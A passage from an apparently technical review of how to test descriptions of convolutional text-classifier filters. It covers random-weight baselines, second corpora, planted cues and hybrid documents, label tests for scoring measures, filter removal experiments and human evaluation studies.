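Their printed formula also subtracts the loss after hiding the phrase from the loss before, so a phrase that the network needs would get a negative value. However, their explanation treats large positive values as important. The printed sign is probably a mistake, but if they calculated the effect that way, the 0.492 would mean the opposite of what they conclude.

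### Randomising the weights

Repeating the whole procedure on a network with random weights is one way to find out how much of a result comes from the procedure itself. If an untrained network's filters get equally good descriptions, good descriptions aren't evidence that training produced anything. Adebayo and colleagues made this kind of check well known in a 2018 paper on saliency maps.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the check to sparse autoencoder features from Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used each trained model, the same model before training, and two versions with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. One of the two random versions kept the trained word vectors. As a control, they ran the trained model with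 a new random vector each time a token appeared, which left nothing consistent to describe.

A language model described each of 100 features drawn from each autoencoder. It then judged, from the description alone, whether marked tokens in a text were the ones that activated the feature. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

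Heap and colleagues were able to separate the trained models from the random ones with a different measurement, which calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew towards the later layers in the trained models, while features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Random features were therefore easy to describe, which partly explains why their descriptions were good.

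Something similar should happen with text filters, because the word vectors already contain information about meaning. If a filter's weights are independent random numbers with a mean of zero, the correlation between its scores for two words, taken over many such filters, equals the cosine similarity of the two word vectors. Baeumel and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.67 between "sofa" and "couch", so a random filter that scores one of them highly will usually score the other highly too. Its top words would probably make it look like a furniture detector.

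Nobody seems to have run this test on the descriptions of convolutional text filters. Marzban and Crick used a random first layer, but they measured accuracy. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, revisits the comparison with random baselines, but for autoencoders. The test takes little compute on a small network. One keeps the word vectors, draws new filter weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and repeats the procedure, from finding the top sentences to computing the selectivity. Trained text filters may well pass, since small models showed the wider gap.

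A filter that fails the test may still have a correct description. If a random filter happens to respond to furniture, "furniture" correctly describes the text that drives it, but it would be wrong to claim that training gave the network a furniture detector.

Randomising the output weights tests a measure of how far a filter moves a prediction. If the ranking of filters stays the same, the measure ignores how the network uses them. In the invented three-filter network, swapping the margin weights of A and B changes A's contribution to the margin for the first positive review from +6.00 to −4.50 and B's from −0.75 to +1.00, but doesn't change a ranking by pooled value.

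### Changing the corpus

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes how examples from a single dataset can mislead. The sentences that most activate a neuron in BERT's final layer often share an obvious theme, but a second dataset may suggest a different theme for the same neuron. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, gives the average as 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets, where 1 would mean the same pattern in every dataset and 4 a different pattern in each.

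"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion to the geometry of BERT's vectors and to ordinary corpora containing only a small share of the sentences people could write. It recommends testing every hypothesis on several datasets.

The description of a first-layer filter with fixed word vectors should change less between corpora. The filter's response to an n-gram doesn't depend on the surrounding text, so a new corpus can only add or remove n-grams. This may reveal a second pattern, but it can't change the response to the first. The responses of deep filters and filters on contextual vectors can change with the surrounding text, and apparently nobody has measured how often their descriptions change between corpora. The FIND experiments used a second corpus, but to measure accuracy.

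The obvious test is to write the description from one corpus and calculate its correlation with the filter's activations on another. A low correlation on the second corpus has at least two possible explanations: the filter may respond to other things there, or the phrase may simply be rarer. Rarity alone can greatly reduce the correlation, as the formula for the Pearson correlation in the previous section shows. Suppose sentences with the phrase have activations two standard deviations above the rest in both corpora. If the phrase is in 5% of the sentences of the first corpus and 0.1% of the second, the correlation drops from 0.44 to 0.06 without any change in the filter's behaviour. The difference in standard deviations and the number of sentences with the phrase are therefore worth reporting as well.

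*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) draws examples from the Pile, a large corpus made up of many smaller ones, and checks that each set of top examples comes from at least two of them. This check is weak, because a set with nine examples from one source and one from another would pass. The paper also notes that the illusion could remain if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

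### Texts with a known cue

None of these tests has known correct answers to check against. Ayers and colleagues had such answers for their Chinese social media posts, because the censorship tool returned the blacklisted phrases. Their network classified 87% of the test posts correctly. Its filters recovered five common phrases, including "Wuhan virus", which accounted for 23.9% of censored posts.

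Comparing the filters with simpler methods is more informative than counting the five phrases they led to. A logistic regression on n-grams led to three of the common phrases, and a topic model did not clearly lead to any. So the filters led to two more phrases than the regression, on one dataset, with a cue that suits both methods because it is a fixed string of characters. Cues such as sarcasm or tone would be a harder test.

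The blacklist determined which posts were censored, but the network could have reached 87% partly through words that often occur near the blacklisted ones. If a filter's top phrases don't match the blacklist, the measure may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the network learned something else.

Such cases are hard to settle without an answer key, as the complaint data from the same study shows. Ayers and colleagues regressed the true outcome in the test texts on the filters' pooled values. The filter they labelled "credit disputes" has an output weight of 0.77 but a regression coefficient of 0.01, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.10. The "banking processes" filter has nearly the same output weight, 0.75, but a coefficient of 0.32. The network may rely on a credit cue that doesn't predict the outcome in new complaints, or other filters may carry the same information and the regression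 may attribute the effect to them.

Planting a cue in the training data removes much of the doubt about whether a measure is valid. One could add a made-up word to 5% of the positive training reviews and none of the negative ones, train the network, and then insert the word into negative test reviews. If the margins of these test reviews hardly change, the network hasn't learned the cue, and a good measure shouldn't report it. If the margins rise by 3.0 on average and the output layer is linear, the average changes in the filters' shares must add up to 3.0, and nearly all of that increase should come from filters that select an n-gram containing the made-up word.

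Hybrid documents serve the same purpose without retraining. Poerner, Schütze and Roth proposed them in 2018 to check whether an explanation method identifies the known cause of a prediction, according to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni. For review filters, one could join three sentences of complaint to three sentences of praise. If the network predicts "negative", the n-grams that lowered the margin most should come from the complaint. About half of randomly chosen n-grams would also come from the complaint, so the share from the complaint has to be well above 50%.

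A text that joins praise and a complaint is unusual input, but this matters little for first-layer filters with fixed word vectors. Max pooling has a larger effect because it keeps only one n-gram per filter from the whole text. A strong phrase in the praise can therefore displace a weaker one that the same filter would have picked out from the complaint alone.

### Testing the score itself

A score can also be flawed when the texts and the filter are fine. Oikarinen and colleagues propose two tests for scores that compare a unit's activations with a concept. They start with the correct concept, so they know which texts have it. The missing labels test removes the concept's label from a random half of those texts, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds the label to random other texts until twice as many texts have it, to imitate a description that is too broad.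 A useful score should fall in both tests.

The table applies both tests to an invented filter. The corpus has 100,000 sentences, 1,000 of which contain the phrase. The filter's mean activation is 5 on sentences with the phrase and 1 on sentences without it. The standard deviation over all sentences is 2, and the range is 10. The 100 sentences that activate the filter most all contain the phrase.

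| Score | Correct labels | Half removed | Number doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.200 |
| Share of the top 100 sentences with the phrase | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.199 | 0.140 | 0.140 |

The missing labels barely change selectivity. The remaining 500 labelled sentences still average 5, and the 500 that lost their label join 99,000 others and raise $\mu_-$ only from 1 to 1.02. The share of top sentences has the opposite weakness, because extra labels can never lower it. People use this score informally when they read a filter's top ten n-grams and decide that a label fits. The purity measure of Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg has the same form, but uses the predicted class instead of the phrase.

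Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on units from image and language models and counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1). To pass, a score must fall in over 90% of cases on both tests. The difference between means, which is selectivity before dividing by the range, fell in 59.8% of cases with missing labels and 99.3% with extra labels. The share of top examples fell in 98.7% of cases with missing labels and 0% with extra labels. Pearson correlation fell in over 99% of cases on both tests. Only five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, the overlap between active texts and texts with the concept (divided by their union), and the area under the precision-recall curve.

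How texts are sampled matters as much as the formula. Correlation passed the test on ordinary samples, but when half of the sample came from the unit's most active texts, the correlation score fell in only 60.3% of cases with extra labels. A mix of the most active texts and random ones is convenient for people to read but a poor basis for a score.

Constructed text is similarly biased towards narrow descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that generated inputs come with incomplete labels. Text that repeats "rude" shows that the filter responds to that word, but it doesn't reveal which sentences without "rude" activate the filter just as much.

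The tests are only a minimum, so a score that passes them may still be unreliable. Cosine similarity passes both tests, but in the previous section it gave a high score to filter C, which is useless. There is also no published version of the tests for convolutional text filters, although the labels would be easy to produce because a program can find every sentence that contains a phrase.

### Removing words or removing filters

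A common test of a contribution measure is to delete the words it rates most important and see how far accuracy falls. Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, object that deleting a word also damages the phrases around it. With filters three, four and five words wide, as in their network, a single word can belong to as many as twelve n-grams, so deleting it can also affect the evidence for many of its neighbours.

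The Elec filter from earlier sections illustrates the distortions. Its activation for "'m really pleased" is 9.50, and blanking out "pleased" lowers it to 4.45. But if the next-best n-gram in the review scores 6.0, max pooling selects that one, and the pooled value falls by 3.50 instead of 5.05. Blanking out "not" in "'m not pleased" raises the activation from 4.24 to 7.64, so the network now treats a complaint as praise. Deleting "not" instead of blanking it out also moves "pleased" from the third position to the second, where it has a different score.

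Xiong and colleagues therefore removed filters, ranking them by relevance propagation and by their gradients, and compared the results with random removal. The table gives accuracy on Yelp reviews, apparently only those the intact network had labelled correctly.

| Filters removed | Random | Highest gradient | Highest relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 92.7% | 91.2% |
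| 5 | 99.2% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 99.3% | 63.0% | 59.7% |

Both rankings clearly found filters that matter, since after seven removals both are more than 36 points below random removal. The experiment is less good at telling the two rankings apart, because they differ by only 3.3 points. On longer reports about bank customers, seven removals left 98.9% when filters were chosen at random, 94.0% when ranked by gradients and 89.1% when ranked by relevance.

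Filter removal is also a circular test of relevance propagation when the output layer is linear and the test measures a single class score. Removing the filters with the highest relevance then lowers that score the most by arithmetic, so relevance propagation couldn't do badly.

A prediction of which wrong label a network will choose is less likely to be right by accident than a prediction that it will make mistakes. Xiong and colleagues took 415 complaints that the network had correctly classified as being about bank accounts. After they removed the ten filters most relevant to that class, the network assigned 69 complaints to "credit card". When they instead removed the ten filters with the largest difference in relevance between "bank account" and "credit card", the number rose to 317. Choosing filters by the difference between "bank account" and "credit reporting" sent 145 complaints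 to "credit reporting", compared with 44 after the first removal. The measure could therefore be used to predict which wrong label the network would choose.

None of this tests what text a filter responds to. Even when a filter is decisive for a prediction, the description of the text it responds to can be completely wrong.

### Asking people

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni gave people three tasks based on explanations of a network with 150 filters. They compared nine explanation methods, two of which picked words or n-grams at random. They recruited 367 crowd workers for the tasks on product reviews, and 121 people with university training in the relevant subjects for the tasks on abstracts of scientific papers. A correct answer scored 1 if the person was confident and 0.5 if they were unsure, and a wrong answer scored -1 or -0.5 in the same way.

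In the first task, workers saw what two networks had relied on and chose the more reasonable network. One of the two was deliberately poor. On product reviews, the best method scored 0.07, which wasn't significantly different from the random methods' 0.02, and the workers hardly agreed with one another. The networks did differ in performance, with F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.81.

In the second task, which was easier, people saw three pieces of evidence and guessed which class the network had predicted. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on thousands of altered copies of the text, scored 0.69 on product reviews. If all the answers had been confident, a score of 0.69 would mean that about 85% were correct. The method that multiplies each pooled value by its positive gradient scored 0.65, relevance propagation for n-grams scored 0.26, and random n-grams scored 0.12. On the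 scientific abstracts, random n-grams scored 0.29, slightly more than relevance propagation for single words (0.26).

In the third task, people had to identify the true class of a text that the network had classified with low confidence. Average scores were close to zero, and the highest was 0.10, on product reviews. When the network was wrong, every method scored below zero, because people mostly chose the same wrong class as the network.

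These results measure how useful or convincing an explanation is, which is different from whether it's accurate. Suppose a network labels a review positive because of the phrase "my 3 year old". An accurate explanation shows that phrase, and a reader who sees it may well guess the label wrong. A method that picks "lovely" from the same review will score better even if "lovely" had no effect on the network. This also makes the low scores of relevance propagation harder to interpret. In the second task, its evidence was much less convincing for wrong predictions than for correct ones, perhaps because wrong predictions often have bad reasons.

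People also reacted to things that have little to do with accuracy. In the first task, they tended to prefer the network with more pieces of evidence, and some penalised awkward fragments that ran across a full stop. The random methods are valuable because, without them, a score of 0.26 would look like a modest success.

People are most useful for judging whether a filter's description is clear enough to apply to new text. They can be given the description and 20 unseen sentences, ten of which strongly activate the filter, and asked to pick out those ten. As a control, they should repeat the task with a different filter's description. The workers in FIND judged word clouds of single filters, but they guessed classes, so their answers don't show whether people could predict activations.

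### A minimum set of tests for each meaning

To support a claim about what text activates a filter, a description should be derived from one part of the corpus and scored on another, using a measure, such as Pearson correlation, that passes both label tests. It should score higher than the best of a set of random phrases, matched for length and frequency and equal in number to the candidate descriptions. A claim that the network learned the pattern also requires the same procedure to score lower on a network with random weights, and a claim that extends beyond one kind of text requires a second corpus. With 300 filters, about 15 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance, so a few impressive examples aren't enough without the number of filters that passed.

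For **how far a filter moves one prediction**, the first check is whether the contribution matches the change in the margin when the filter's value is replaced with the stated baseline. A mismatch means a mistake in the code if the output layer is linear, but it may be genuine if there is a hidden layer, in which case it also helps to remove small groups of filters. Neither comparison shows that the selected n-gram is responsible. Testing that requires a planted word or a set of hybrid documents, after confirming that the network responds to the cue.

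Claims about **how much accuracy depends on a filter** need held-out texts, at least two baseline values, and a comparison with removing the same number of random filters. They also need a significance test on the changed labels. In the earlier example, where seven labels changed for the worse and five for the better, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.77. If ten get worse and two get better, the p-value is 0.04, which is suggestive for a filter chosen in advance but weak for one chosen because its removal did the most harm out of 300. Retraining the network from several random starts would show whether each version depends on a similar filter or whether the result is specific to one network.
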